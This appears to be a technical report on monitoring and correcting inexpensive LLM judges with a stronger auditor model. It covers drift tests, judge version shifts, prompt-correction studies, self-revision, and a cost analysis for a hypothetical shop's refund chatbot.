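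The operator also has to test each topic separately. In one simulation, only the helpfulness of creative-writing answers fell, and the cheap judge missed the decline. A test that pooled all topics never detected it, even when the auditor scored 30% of items. Separate tests for each topic detected it in about 72% of runs. At the shop, the overall average could hide a fault confined to refunds in the same way.

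Li's anchor test pools results across topics, so it could miss a change in the auditor that affects only refund replies. It also works only if the anchor labels are still correct. If the shop extends its refund period from 30 to 60 days, an auditor that correctly applies the new policy will disagree with the old labels and seem to have drifted.

The monitor can also miss a real problem. When the product got worse and the auditor stayed the same, the monitor correctly identified the product as the cause in 41 of 60 runs on chatbot answers and 56 of 60 on summaries. In most of the other runs, it raised no alarm.

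An operator with some human labels can run a similar monitor without relying on the auditor alone. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combined a few human labels with many from a model and kept false alarms below a 15% target throughout a question-answering test.

### Changes that an average can hide

The betting test tracks the average gap between the auditor's judgments and people's. If an update made the shop's auditor wrongly fail another 3% of replies and wrongly pass another 3%, its error rate would rise from 7% to 13%, but the average gap would stay the same and the test would probably miss the change.

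Real updates can have opposite effects on different items. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had successive versions of three models score the same machine learning research proposals. Gemma 4 was only about a tenth of a standard deviation stricter than Gemma 3 on average, but it was much stricter on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones.

Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although its written comments were still specific to each one. A team using it to pick the best 30% of proposals would have replaced 59% of the previous version's choices. The third model, Qwen, became more lenient, which contradicts the common belief that newer judges are stricter.

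Zhang and Yang recommend asking three questions before adopting a new version, using about 200 judgments on anchors:

1. Does it still separate good items from bad ones? If not, don't use it.
2. Does it rank items differently, by more than two runs of the same version would? If so, re-score the old items or keep the old version.
3. Has it only become stricter or more lenient? If so, adjust its scores to match the old scale.

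They settled the exact thresholds for these questions after seeing some of the results, so an operator should treat those thresholds as a starting point. For a pass-or-fail auditor, the simplest equivalent is to keep separate counts of false fails on good anchors and false passes on bad ones. The shop could run a betting test on each count, with a higher alarm threshold to allow for the extra tests.

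Anchors are better for detecting a change in an auditor than for measuring its size. Gemma's shift was almost three times as large on the anchors as on the other proposals. Zhang and Yang found that GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 by 0.45 standard deviations on the anchors but 0.73 on the larger set.

### How quickly judges age as chatbots improve

A judge can become less accurate just because the product improves, because a stronger chatbot's remaining mistakes may be harder to spot. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this by training three models of 8 to 24 billion parameters to judge answers from weaker models, then evaluating them on answers from stronger ones. Each judge had to pick the correct answer from a pair, and got credit only if it did so with the answers in both orders.

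Every trained judge did worse with the stronger models' answers to competition mathematics problems, by about 1 to 6 percentage points. On multiple-choice questions from many subjects, the loss was always less than 2 points. Training the judges on the stronger models' answers instead raised their accuracy on those answers by up to 7.6 points in mathematics.

The same models also lost accuracy when they judged from a prompt alone, without special training. The loss was about 3 to 5 points on the stronger models' mathematics answers and a little over 1 point on the multiple-choice questions. Out-of-date training can't explain those losses, so harder answers are probably part of the cause. Correcting the prompt may not recover accuracy lost to harder answers, because the judge may be unable to detect the mistake however clearly the rubric describes it. However, these untrained judges were weak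 to begin with and got at most 41% of the pairs right.

Unfamiliar questions often lowered the judges' performance more than stronger answers did. Trained judges did up to 10 points worse on questions they hadn't seen in training, which suggests that new kinds of traffic deserve as much attention as a new chatbot.

None of this shows how many months a judge stays useful. Singh and colleagues compared weaker models with stronger ones instead of following a judge over time, and all the models are now old. The natural time for an operator to check the judge is when the chatbot changes. If a shop upgrades its chatbot and the cheap judge then fails fewer replies, the chatbot may have improved, or the judge may be missing more of the chatbot's mistakes. Only fresh labels on the new chatbot's replies can show which has happened.

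### What to check, and when to leave the prompt alone

When disagreements rise or scores fall, the shop should start with the checks that are cheap and could make the later ones unnecessary:

1. Look through the records for a change to the chatbot, the refund policy, a prompt, a setting or either model's version. Check for missing verdicts too.
2. Re-judge the anchor set with both models. If the cheap judge has changed, restore the old version or test the current prompt again on the holdout set. If the auditor has changed, stop using its recent disagreements until it has passed the test for choosing an auditor again.
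3. If neither model has changed, compare disagreement rates topic by topic. If they are steady within each topic, recalculate the overall rate using last month's mix of topics. In the refund example, this would bring the rate back to 12% and show that the traffic was responsible.
4. Send a fixed set of saved customer messages to the current chatbot and judge its new replies. Because the messages are the same as before, an increase in bad replies points to the chatbot.
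5. If the cause is still unclear, have people label a random sample of recent replies, including some on which the models agree.

A new audit is needed after events such as a new model behind the chatbot or either judge, a policy change, or the launch of a new kind of product, even if no alarm has sounded. After a policy change, people should first relabel the anchors it affects. Regular random audits are still necessary for gradual changes, although in most of Kleinkop and colleagues' trials, corrections triggered by rising errors did at least as well as scheduled ones.

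The shop should leave the cheap judge's prompt alone while it suspects the auditor has changed, because a correction could copy the auditor's new mistakes into the prompt. If only the chatbot has gotten worse, the shop should fix the chatbot and still leave the prompt alone. When bad replies rise from 20% to 30%, for example, disagreements increase even though the cheap judge still catches 55% of the bad ones.

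A temporary change in traffic is another poor reason to rewrite the prompt. Kleinkop and colleagues tested their corrections on streams of shopping conversations whose typical scores shifted abruptly. On one type of stream, prompts from their method of generating twelve rubrics typically had 58% less error than the original prompt just before the shift, but 12% more just after it. A rubric that the shop rewrites for the January rush of returns could do badly in February.

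A correction is justified when people confirm that the cheap judge misjudges a particular kind of current reply, and that kind of reply is likely to keep arriving. For example, if the shop has started selling gift cards and the rubric doesn't cover them, the shop should add a rule and test it like any other correction.

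## Whether corrections have made cheap judges more accurate

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have directly tested whether the audit cycle makes a cheap judge more accurate. Such a test would run a cheap judge on a stream of items, apply corrections based on a stronger model's verdicts on a sample of them, and compare the judge's verdicts with human labels that played no part in the corrections. Researchers would need those labels to tell whether the judge had become more accurate or only matched the stronger model more often.

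Several studies come close to testing whether an auditor's corrections make a cheap judge more accurate. PromptOps comes closest, since it tested repeated corrections to two inexpensive judges and scored the results against human ratings. Wahi revised a code judge over six rounds, but most of the labels came from another model, so the results mainly measure agreement with that model rather than accuracy. Netflix tuned its judges on human labels and AutoRefine relied on real outcomes, so neither shows what an auditor's verdicts would have achieved.

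### Corrections over a stream of 500 turns

Kleinkop and colleagues tested two judges, GPT-5.4-nano and a compressed version of Gemma 4, a 26-billion-parameter model that anyone can download. Each judge scored 500 turns of German and English shopping conversations from 1 to 5, and the researchers compared each score with the average human score for that turn. GPT-5.4, a stronger model, helped rewrite the judges' prompts.

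Corrections came after turns 20, 50, 95, 163, 265 and 417. Each correction could use only turns the judge had already scored, so the judge always scored new turns with a prompt written before they arrived. This is closer to real deployment than tuning a prompt once and testing it on a fixed set.

The researchers used five methods to change a prompt. GEPA rewrites the instructions, and SIMBA adds either a rule or a worked example at each step. A third method chooses from twelve rubrics that GPT-5.4 proposes. The last two keep the instructions unchanged and search for the most useful set of worked examples. The researchers screened 23 versions and combinations of these methods and kept six for each judge.

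In the main experiment, the typical human score changed abruptly after turn 214. The experiment used three types of stream, each with a different change, and three streams of each type. Testing twelve set-ups on each type produced 36 results, each the median of three runs.

Over the whole stream, the corrected prompts had less error than the original prompt in 35 of the 36 cases. The reduction was typically about 28% and at most 49%. In the best set-up for GPT-5.4-nano on one type of stream, the average error fell from roughly 0.75 points to 0.50.

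This is good evidence that repeated corrections can make a cheap judge more accurate, but the feedback came from people, not GPT-5.4. The system received a human score for every turn right after the judge finished judging it. An auditor would check only a small share of the turns and get some of them wrong. In the shop's case, it would be wrong in one of every six disagreements.

The original prompt may also have been easy to improve on. Software generated it from a one-sentence description of bias, although the human annotations also covered toxicity and personalisation. An operator that has already written a careful rubric should expect a smaller gain.

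### What happened when the scores shifted

In the 51 turns just after the shift, the corrected prompts did worse than the original in 9 of the 36 results. Eight of the nine came from set-ups that included the twelve-rubric method. The table gives four set-ups on the type of stream where the losses were largest. The figures are the typical change in error compared with the original prompt, so a minus sign means less error:

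| Judge and method | Just before the shift | Just after | After the next correction | End of the stream |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4-nano, twelve rubrics | −55% | +78% | +106% | −36% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, GEPA then examples | −57% | −14% | −24% | −19% |
| Gemma 4, SIMBA | −53% | −29% | −47% | −52% |
| Gemma 4, examples only | −43% | −24% | −34% | −50% |

In the first row, the correction at turn 265 left the judge with about twice the error of the original prompt. The way the system chose its test items may explain this. By default, it wrote a new prompt from the turns since the last correction but tested it on the batch before that correction. At turn 265, the test batch covered turns 96 to 163, before the shift. A prompt suited to the old traffic could easily score best on that batch. An operator should include some of the newest labelled items in the set that decides between prompts.

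After the last correction, at turn 417, every set-up again had less error than the original prompt, but for ten of the twelve set-ups the advantage was smaller than it had been just before the shift.

Kleinkop and colleagues suggest that the prompts had become too specialised, but their experiments don't establish the cause. The rubrics may have taught the judges which scores were common rather than how to tell good replies from bad ones. Average error doesn't distinguish between the two, so an operator should also check whether the judge still gives better replies higher scores.

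Worked examples sometimes gave steadier results. On another type of stream, Gemma 4 with well-chosen examples had an average error between 0.53 and 0.57 at every stage, including just after the shift. With GPT-5.4-nano, examples from a smaller search also kept the error fairly steady but reduced it by only about 10%.

### Correcting on a schedule or after errors

The researchers also tested whether to correct a judge when its errors rise instead of at fixed times. The software tracked error over the last 20 or 50 turns and started a correction when it reached a threshold of 0.4 or 0.6 points. It then cleared the record, so at least 20 or 50 more turns had to pass before the next correction. For reasons of cost, this test covered only GPT-5.4-nano, two methods and one type of stream. These are the average errors over the whole stream:

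| When a correction starts | GEPA | Twelve rubrics |
|---|---:|---:|
| Error of 0.4 over 20 turns | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Error of 0.6 over 20 turns | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Error of 0.4 over 50 turns | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Error of 0.6 over 50 turns | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Fixed schedule | 0.59 | 0.53 |

Corrections triggered by errors matched or beat scheduled ones in seven of the eight settings. The paper reports the scheduled GEPA result as 0.59 in one place and 0.55 in another, but the count is seven with either figure.

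The best setting also made the most corrections. Its threshold of 0.4 was below the judge's average error, so it could have started a correction nearly every 20 turns, or up to 25 times in a stream, while the fixed schedule allowed only six. Its advantage may therefore come from correcting more often rather than from choosing better moments. A fairer comparison would give both approaches the same number of corrections.

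The shop could not copy this trigger exactly, because it doesn't know the cheap judge's error as it happens. If it used the disagreement rate instead, a rise in that rate should lead to an investigation rather than an automatic rewrite.

### Smaller tests with human labels

Dropbox's *How we optimized Dash's relevance judge with DSPy* describes correcting a judge that rates a document's relevance to a search from 1 to 5. Dropbox wanted to move the judge to a cheaper model, gpt-oss-120b, and used GEPA to revise the prompt based on the judge's disagreements with human ratings. For each disagreement, the feedback included the size and direction of the error, the human's explanation and the judge's reasoning. The error fell by 45%, from 8.83 to 4.86 on a normalised scale, according to sysdesign-wiki's summary of the same title (2026).

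The old prompt had been tuned by hand for OpenAI's o3, and its results got worse when Dropbox moved it to the cheaper model. Part of the gain therefore came from fitting the prompt to the new model. An operator that has just switched to a cheaper judge may see a similar improvement, but the next round is unlikely to bring another 45%.

Adding worked examples has produced more mixed results. Dussert (2026), in *Who judges the judges?*, tested four small models, with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, on whether chatbot replies complied with rules on matters such as privacy and transparency. Each judge answered four yes-or-no questions about a reply. Dussert then added five labelled examples per criterion to the prompts and scored the judges on 44 cases:

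| Judge | Change in agreement with the labels |
|---|---:|
| Gemma 3 4B | +11.8 points |
| Phi-4-mini | +8.3 points |
| Mistral 7B | +5.1 points |
| Qwen3 1.7B | −0.2 points |

Qwen3's overall agreement changed little, but it changed a lot on some criteria. The same examples raised its agreement by 43.7 points on attempts to hijack the chatbot with hidden instructions and lowered it by 30 points on whether a reply left important decisions to people.

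The test is too small to measure the gains precisely. Dussert estimates that the margin of error for a single criterion, with about ten cases, is at least 15 points and probably closer to 30, because the four answers about one reply are related. By the same reasoning, the margin for 44 cases would be about 7 to 14 points, which is as large as most of the gains.

The 25 examples may have come from the same collection as the 44 scored cases. That collection contained only 49 cases, so at least 20 of the scored cases would have already appeared in the prompt with their answers, and the gains would partly reflect copying.

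Changing the order of the four questions had effects of a similar size. One reordering lowered Phi-4-mini's agreement by 11.2 points, more than the examples had added. When a new prompt improves a small judge's score, an operator should try the same content in another order before attributing the improvement to the content.

*Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) reports a similar experiment that kept its test items separate. The researchers drew examples from 20 labelled samples, and the judge's average agreement with people on 10 other samples rose from 0.80 to 0.86, though 10 samples are too few to rule out chance.

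None of these tests used an auditor. Dussert labeled the compliance cases alone, and no outside experts checked the labels, so even the human standard for those cases is one person's reading of the rules.

### How far a judge can improve on its own

If a cheap judge could improve just as much by reviewing its own work, the operator wouldn't need to pay for an auditor. Jwa, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Becoming Experienced Judges*, tested a method called Learning While Evaluating, in which a judge revises its own instructions without labels or a stronger model. The judge chose the better of two answers to a question about an image. For each pair, it went through these steps:

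1. It read its general advice on judging and wrote instructions for this particular pair.
2. It judged the pair with those instructions.
3. It criticised its own judgment and noted lessons for the future.
4. After every four pairs, it rewrote the general advice to include the lessons.

A cheaper version, Selective Learning While Evaluating, first judged every pair twice, with the answers in opposite orders. It kept the verdict when the two agreed and went through the four steps only when they didn't. The judge in the main experiment was GPT-4.1, on about 2,200 pairs from two collections:

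| Method | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fixed prompt | 62.9% | 80.8% |
| New instructions for each pair, no lessons kept | 66.1% | 81.5% |
| Learning While Evaluating | 74.5% | 79.9% |
| Selective version | 67.6% | 83.6% |
| TextGrad, tuned on labelled examples | 73.0% | 82.1% |

On the first collection, self-revision raised accuracy by 11.6 points, slightly more than tuning on labelled examples did. Most of that gain seems to come from the accumulated lessons, because writing new instructions without keeping lessons added only 3.2 points. On the second collection, the full method lowered accuracy by about a point.

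The selective version improved accuracy on both collections. It changes a verdict only when the judge has contradicted itself between the two orders. One order then gives the right answer and the other the wrong one, so the original verdict on those pairs is right half the time by definition. Based on the published figures, the selective version was right on about 74% of such pairs in the first collection and 65% in the second.

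Jwa and colleagues also report much larger gains, of 12 and 6 points, on a stricter measure that counts a pair as correct only if the judge is right in both orders. This measure favors the selective version, which changes verdicts only on pairs where the judge contradicts itself. Those pairs already count as wrong, so the score could hardly fall.

In a longer 2025 version of the paper, Jwa and colleagues tried the selective version on two more judges. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was already good, improved by about 1 point. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved by 23 and 28 points, but the fixed prompt probably didn't suit that model. With that prompt, it had contradicted itself on more than half of the pairs and was right on only 47% in one collection, which is worse than guessing.

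These results suggest that some of the improvement after an audit might have happened without an auditor. They are weaker evidence about cheap judges, because GPT-4.1 was not a small model. When the researchers tried Qwen3-VL-235B, a large open model, it often failed to write usable instructions for itself. A cheaper model would probably do worse.

Self-revision also can't find errors the judge makes consistently. If the shop's judge passed the late refund every time, selective self-revision would skip that case. An auditor that reads the same rubric more sceptically might flag it.

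A judge also can't reliably predict how a change to its instructions will affect its answers, so asking it about a new rubric is no substitute for testing the rubric. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) added a short misleading statement to a simple arithmetic problem. GPT-5.5's answer changed from 623 to 622 in nine of ten attempts, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's did in all ten. When asked whether the addition would change its answer, each model said it would not.

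### Whether a stronger model gives better feedback

Few studies compare a stronger model's feedback with a model's own feedback. *Chain-of-Experience for Continual LLM Improvement* (Tu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison on mathematics problems. A model attempted each problem up to 20 times and received comments after each attempt, either from itself or from another model. In a third condition, it learned only whether its answer was right.

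On the harder of two sets of problems, GPT-5 mini benefited more from GPT-5's comments than from its own. GPT-5 mini's comments were of little use to GPT-5, which got 74.5% of the problems right with them, compared with 82.8% when it learned only whether each answer was right. How useful the comments were thus depended on how good the commenting model was at the task, which is the basic argument for using a stronger model as the auditor.

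On an easier exam, GPT-5 mini scored 94.4% with GPT-5's comments and 93.0% with the correct-or-incorrect signal. The exam had only 30 problems, so the difference is less than half a problem.

Tu and colleagues also found that self-feedback, which doesn't supply missing facts, made most models worse at questions whose answers they had to look up.

The experiment differs considerably from an audit because the model received comments on a problem it was about to retry, whereas an audit's corrections have to help the judge with new replies. The scores are also the best reached at any point in the 20 rounds, which makes every method look better than it would in practice.

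Han and Kim's rubric experiment comes closer to testing the audit's central assumption, that disagreements show which parts of a rubric need rewriting. Claude Opus 5.5 rewrote the 23 clauses on which their five judges, three of them small models, disagreed most. For comparison, it followed the same instructions to rewrite 23 clauses chosen at random from the rest.

On news summaries, rewriting the disputed rubric clauses raised agreement among the panel's judges by 0.074 more than rewriting random ones. But on all three datasets, the panel agreed less with human ratings after the targeted edits than after the random ones, by 0.007 to 0.022, though each difference could be due to chance. On medical conversations, the panel was also 0.023 further from the doctors' verdicts after the targeted edits than with the original rubric, but that difference was not significant once the researchers corrected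 for their nine comparisons.

An audit might do better. No judge on the panel acted as an auditor, so a disagreement gave the rewriting model no indication of which verdict was more likely to be right. The researchers also measured the panel's combined scores, which could hide a gain by one small judge. Still, this is the most careful evidence on rewriting a rubric from disagreements alone, and the rewriting increased agreement without improving accuracy. *Lineage Is Memory* (2026) cites a similar result by Yang, in which tuning a system to score well with judges that weren't anchored to ground truth raised the scores they gave it but didn't make it better on new items.

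### Whether small judges can use longer rubrics

An accurate correction helps only if the cheap judge can follow it. Corrections tend to make rubrics longer, and Eliav's tests showed that models follow long lists of rules less reliably than short ones. There is little direct evidence on how a small judge's accuracy changes as its rubric grows.

One study of AI tutors suggests that small models can benefit from long instructions. In *Geist in the Machine* (2026), researchers tuned a tutor's prompts separately for Qwen 3.5 9B, a small model, and Claude Haiku 4.5, a stronger one. Tuning added about 300 lines to the Qwen prompts and about 60 to the Haiku prompts. When the researchers swapped the prompts, Haiku's short additions raised Qwen's score by 17.2 points, but Qwen scored much higher with its own long prompts. Haiku scored 27.8 points lower with Qwen's prompts than with no tuning.

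Each of those results comes from three runs of a single teaching scenario, and tutoring is a different task from judging. If the pattern holds for judges, the auditor's own rubric may be too brief for the cheap judge, and a rubric that suits the cheap judge may hamper the auditor. The two models could then need different wordings of the same criteria, which would complicate the audit because some disagreements would come from the wording.

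A judge may be able to check several rubric criteria in one call. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, checking criteria together instead of one at a time saved computation and changed accuracy on research reports only slightly, in either direction. An operator can compare both methods on its holdout set.

### A test that would settle the question

A decisive experiment would start with one cheap judge, one prompt and one stream of real items, then develop several versions of the prompt in parallel. The same model would do the rewriting for every version, using the same sampled items. Only the feedback would differ:

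| Version | Feedback for the rewriting model | What a comparison with the audited version would measure |
|---|---|---|
| Audited | The auditor's verdicts and reasons | |
| Unchanged | None, and no rewriting | The total effect of the audit |
| Self-corrected | The cheap judge's own review of its verdicts | The value of using a stronger model |
| Sham | Invented criticism, written without any verdicts | The value of real feedback over mere rewriting |
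| Human-corrected | Human labels and reasons | The cost of the auditor's mistakes |

The sham version adapts an idea from *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (2025), which had a model invent feedback on answers without seeing their scores. This control is important because a strong model may improve a weak prompt simply by rewriting it clearly.

People would then label a random sample of later items without seeing any model's verdict. Each version would get two scores, one for accuracy against these labels and one for agreement with the auditor. The gap between them matters. Suppose the corrections lead the cheap judge to adopt the auditor's verdict in a share *f* of their disagreements, regardless of which model was right. With *c* and *a* as the two models' error rates and *s* as the share of items that both get wrong, the changes are:

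- gain in accuracy = *f* × (*c* − *a*)
- gain in agreement = *f* × (*c* + *a* − 2*s*)

For the shop, if *f* were one half, accuracy would rise by 4 points to 89% and agreement by 6 points to 94%, so a third of the apparent improvement would not be a gain in accuracy. If the auditor were no more accurate than the cheap judge, agreement would still rise but accuracy would stay the same. A result better than the first formula predicts would mean that the judge had learned something more general from the corrections than the auditor's verdicts, or that the rewriting had filtered out some of the auditor's mistakes.

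The audited and self-corrected versions are the hardest to compare, because the difference between them could be small. Suppose that, of the two, only the audited prompt is right on 3.75% of items and only the self-corrected prompt is right on 2.25%, a difference of 1.5 points. Detecting that difference would take about 2,100 labelled items by Kotawala's formula, compared with about 780 for the shop's original correction.

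Even with many labels, running each version once would compare only two particular prompts, and a second attempt at rewriting might turn out quite differently, so the whole process has to run many times for each version. If accuracy varied between attempts with a standard deviation of 2 points, each version would need about 28 runs to detect a 1.5-point difference 80% of the time, by the usual power calculation. Every run can be scored against the same human labels, so the extra runs would take more computing time but no more human work. PromptOps had three runs for each set-up and type of stream, enough to detect large effects but not a difference this small.

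The researchers should choose their measures in advance, as Han and Kim did, and continue for several rounds with at least one change in the traffic. The result could depend on when they take the final score. On the worst PromptOps streams, a test that ended at turn 214 would have shown that the twelve-rubric method had cut GPT-5.4-nano's error by more than half, but one that covered the next 51 turns would have shown it to be much worse than no correction.

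## What the audits cost, and what else the money could buy

Nobody has yet measured how much an audit improves a cheap judge, so an operator has good reason to compare the audit's cost with other uses of the money. In a busy system, the auditor's fees can be a small part of that cost. People's time may cost as much as the fees, and wrong verdicts stand until somebody corrects their cause.

### A daily budget

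The cost of a cheap judge and its audit has five parts:

cost per day = *Nc* + *na* + *ka* + *R* ÷ *d* + *mh*

Here *N* items arrive each day, and each verdict from the cheap model costs *c*. The auditor re-judges *n* of those items and *k* anchors at a price of *a* each. Writing and testing a correction costs *R* in model fees and happens every *d* days. People check *m* items a day at a cost of *h* each.

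Li assumes that each judgment uses about 600 tokens of input and 30 of output. At that length, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite costs $0.000195 per verdict and Gemini 3.1 Pro costs $0.00156, eight times as much. Suppose the shop uses these two models, audits 5% of replies and corrects the prompt once a month:

| | Amount | Cost per day |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cheap verdicts | 100,000 a day | $19.50 |
| Audits | 5,000 a day | $7.80 |
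| Anchors re-judged by the auditor | 200 a day | $0.31 |
| Model fees for corrections | $3 a month | $0.10 |
| Human checks | 214 a month | $7.13 |
| Total | | $34.84 |

The $3 covers a long GEPA run of 7,000 trial judgments, tests on holdout and live replies, and 92 rewriting calls, assuming each rewriting call costs as much as ten audits. The 214 human checks cover 36 disagreements, 88 agreements and the 90 replies on which the old and new prompts differ in shadow mode. Each check costs $1 if it takes two minutes and the employee costs $30 an hour. Before starting, the shop also has to label about 200 anchors and 780 holdout replies, which would cost another $980 at the same rate.

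Using the stronger model on every reply would cost $156 a day, more than four times as much. Cutting the sampling rate from 5% to 1% would reduce the audit budget by only $6.24 a day.

Li's own monitor was much more expensive in relative terms, at about 64% of the cost of using the strong judge on everything. Its test streams had only 1,200 items, and the number of audits needed to notice a problem doesn't fall when there is less traffic. Re-judging 200 anchors a day adds 0.2% to the auditor's full workload at the shop, but it would add 20% for an operator with 1,000 items a day.

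A small system may therefore be better off without a cheap judge. If the shop audited 1,000 replies a day and kept the other costs in the table, the audit would cost $9.10 a day regardless of traffic. Each verdict from the cheap judge costs about 0.14 cents less than one from the stronger model, so the shop would need about 6,700 replies a day to break even. That number falls to about 1,400 if the stronger model would need the same amount of human checking.

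### Current prices, discounts and longer prompts

The balance between the two models' costs varies widely. OpenAI lists GPT-6 Luna at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens, and GPT-6 Astra at exactly 100 times those prices. Anthropic lists Claude Haiku 4.5 at $1 and $5, and Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 and $20. With Li's token counts, the shop's daily costs would be:

| Cheap judge and auditor | Cheap judge on everything | 1% audit | 5% audit | Auditor on everything |
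|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Pro | $19.50 | $1.56 | $7.80 | $156 |
| GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol | $7.50 | $1.50 | $7.50 | $150 |
| GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Astra | $7.50 | $7.50 | $37.50 | $750 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 and Opus 5.5 | $75.00 | $3.00 | $15.00 | $300 |

With Luna and Astra, auditing 1% of replies costs as much as judging all of them once with the cheap judge. With the Claude pair, the auditor costs only four times as much per verdict as the cheap judge, so using the cheap judge saves less.

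All these figures assume that the models output only a verdict. Written critiques cost more, and so does the reasoning some models produce before they answer. With 300 output tokens instead of 30, Luna would cost $21 a day and running Astra on everything would cost $2,100 a day. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, setting Gemini 3.8 Flash to a high reasoning effort roughly doubled its cost without changing the study's main conclusions.

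An audit can wait a few hours, so the shop can use discounts for work that isn't urgent. OpenAI's model page *GPT-6 Astra* lists batch requests at half the standard price, and Anthropic also halves its prices for batches. For the newer GPT-6.2 models, OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists discounts of 30% for results within two hours and 40% for results within eight.

Prompt caching is a discount on text that many requests share. Anthropic charges a tenth of the normal input price to reuse stored text, and 1.25 times the normal price to store it for five minutes. OpenAI's rates for GPT-6 models follow the same pattern. The shop sends more than one request a second on average, so it would rarely pay for storage.

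Caching saves the most money when corrections have made the rubric longer. If a year of corrections adds 1,000 tokens, the cheap judge reads another 100 million tokens a day. With Luna, that adds $10 a day, more than all its verdicts cost before, or about $1 with caching. With Haiku 4.5, it adds $100 a day, or $10 with caching. To get the discount, the operator has to put the rubric at the start of the prompt and the reply at the end, and very short prompts may not qualify. An operator that can't use caching could save more by deleting rules that no longer help than by auditing less.

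### How long verdicts take and how long errors last

An audit after the fact doesn't delay any verdict, but with escalation some customers wait for the cheap judge and then for the stronger model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026) puts the typical delay at 0.5 to 5 seconds for a language model and 10 to 70 milliseconds for a specialised decision model. Corrections can slow the cheap judge slightly, especially if they make it write more before its verdict.

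A second delay runs from the first wrong verdict of some kind until the shop releases a correction. Suppose a fault causes *f* wrong verdicts a day, the auditor re-judges a share *p* of replies, and it catches a share *q* of the errors it sees. The average time needed to find *r* examples is

*r* ÷ (*f* × *p* × *q*) days

The shop's auditor catches 10 of every 15 errors that it sees, so *q* is about 0.67. Suppose the staff need five examples to recognise a pattern, then take seven days to write, test and release a correction:

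| Wrong verdicts per day | Sampling rate | Days to find five | Days until correction | Wrong verdicts by then |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 200 | 1% | 3.8 | 10.8 | 2,150 |
| 200 | 5% | 0.8 | 7.8 | 1,550 |
| 20 | 1% | 37.5 | 44.5 | 890 |
| 20 | 5% | 7.5 | 14.5 | 290 |

For the common fault, most of the delay comes from the seven days of work, so faster testing would help more than extra audits. For the rare fault, the sampling rate matters a lot. The shop can get the same benefit for less money if it guesses the right topic and audits it more heavily.

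The formula uses the auditor's average success rate, but the auditor may catch one kind of error every time and another kind never. If it never catches a fault, no sampling rate will shorten the delay.

After a correction, the shop can also run the new prompt on old replies. Re-judging a day of past traffic costs $19.50. This is worthwhile if the shop can still reverse the decisions, but it can't easily withdraw a refund it has already promised.

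A gradual or narrow decline in quality takes longer to detect than these figures suggest, because a few bad replies don't prove that anything has changed. For Li's simulated decline in creative-writing answers, 60 runs at each sampling rate, each with 900 items after the change, gave these results:

| Items scored by the strong judge | Declines missed | Typical items before detection | Cost compared with scoring everything |
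|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 98% | 789 | 24% |
| 20% | 50% | 660 | 33% |
| 30% | 28% | 585 | 43% |
| 100% | 2% | 327 | 100% |

The detection times count only the runs in which the monitor detected the decline. Li also tested a monitor that started at a low sampling rate and raised it as evidence of a decline built up. Starting from 10%, it missed 53% of declines at 28% of the full cost, so it was nearly as reliable as a fixed 20% rate and a little cheaper.

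### One-line criteria and averaged scores

Some ways to improve a cheap judge need no audit. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (Lail and Markham, 2026) compared several on 1,753 examples from RewardBench 2. Each example has a question and four answers, one of which is correct or clearly best. The judge scored each answer from 1 to 10 and got credit only if the best answer scored strictly higher than the other three.

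One technique added a single sentence to the prompt, which varied with the type of question. For mathematics, the sentence told the judge to focus on whether the reasoning was valid, the steps correct and the final answer accurate. Lail and Markham settled on these sentences before collecting any data. Another technique asked for eight scores per answer and averaged them. The judge processed the prompt once and generated eight responses, so the researchers counted the input cost once and the output cost eight times.

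For escalation, they used the spread of the cheaper model's eight scores as a sign of uncertainty. They tried replacing uncertain scores with GPT-5.4's, blending the two models' scores, and making more GPT-5.4 calls when the cheaper model was less certain. The main results, with costs relative to one GPT-5.4 score per answer, were:

| Method | Judge | Accuracy | Relative cost |
|---|---|---:|---:|
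| One score | GPT-5.4 | 71.7% | 1.0 |
| One score, with criterion | GPT-5.4 | 74.7% | 1.1 |
| Eight scores | GPT-5.4 | 81.5% | 5.0 |
| Eight scores, with criterion | GPT-5.4 | 83.6% | 5.3 |
| Eight scores | GPT-5.4-nano | 71.4% | 0.4 |
| Eight scores, with criterion | GPT-5.4-mini | 81.5% | 1.2 |
| Eight scores, with criterion | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.8% | 1.3 |
| Extra calls when uncertain | GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4 | 74.9% | 1.6 |
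| Blended scores | GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4 | 80.2% | 6.1 |

Using criteria and averaging scores gave better accuracy than escalation for less money. With both, GPT-5.4-mini was as accurate as the average of eight GPT-5.4 scores, at about a quarter of the cost. Averaging helped weaker models more, adding 19.1 points for nano, 14.4 for mini and 9.8 for the full GPT-5.4. Averaging three scores per answer gave about 70% of the gain from averaging eight.

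Showing the judge a scored example raised accuracy by 1 or 2 points when the judge scored once, but did not usefully improve an average of eight scores. Combining all the techniques gave 82.6% accuracy at 6.8 times the baseline cost, which was also worse value than using only criteria and averaging.

Escalation had two disadvantages in this test. First, the spread of scores was a poor guide to errors. In a random pair of examples, one that the judge got wrong and one that it got right, the wrong one would have the wider spread only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Second, replacing some of the four scores rarely changed which answer came first. This second problem wouldn't affect the shop, because its judge gives each reply its own verdict. The two escalation results in the table also come from only about 340 examples, with margins of error of more than 4 points.

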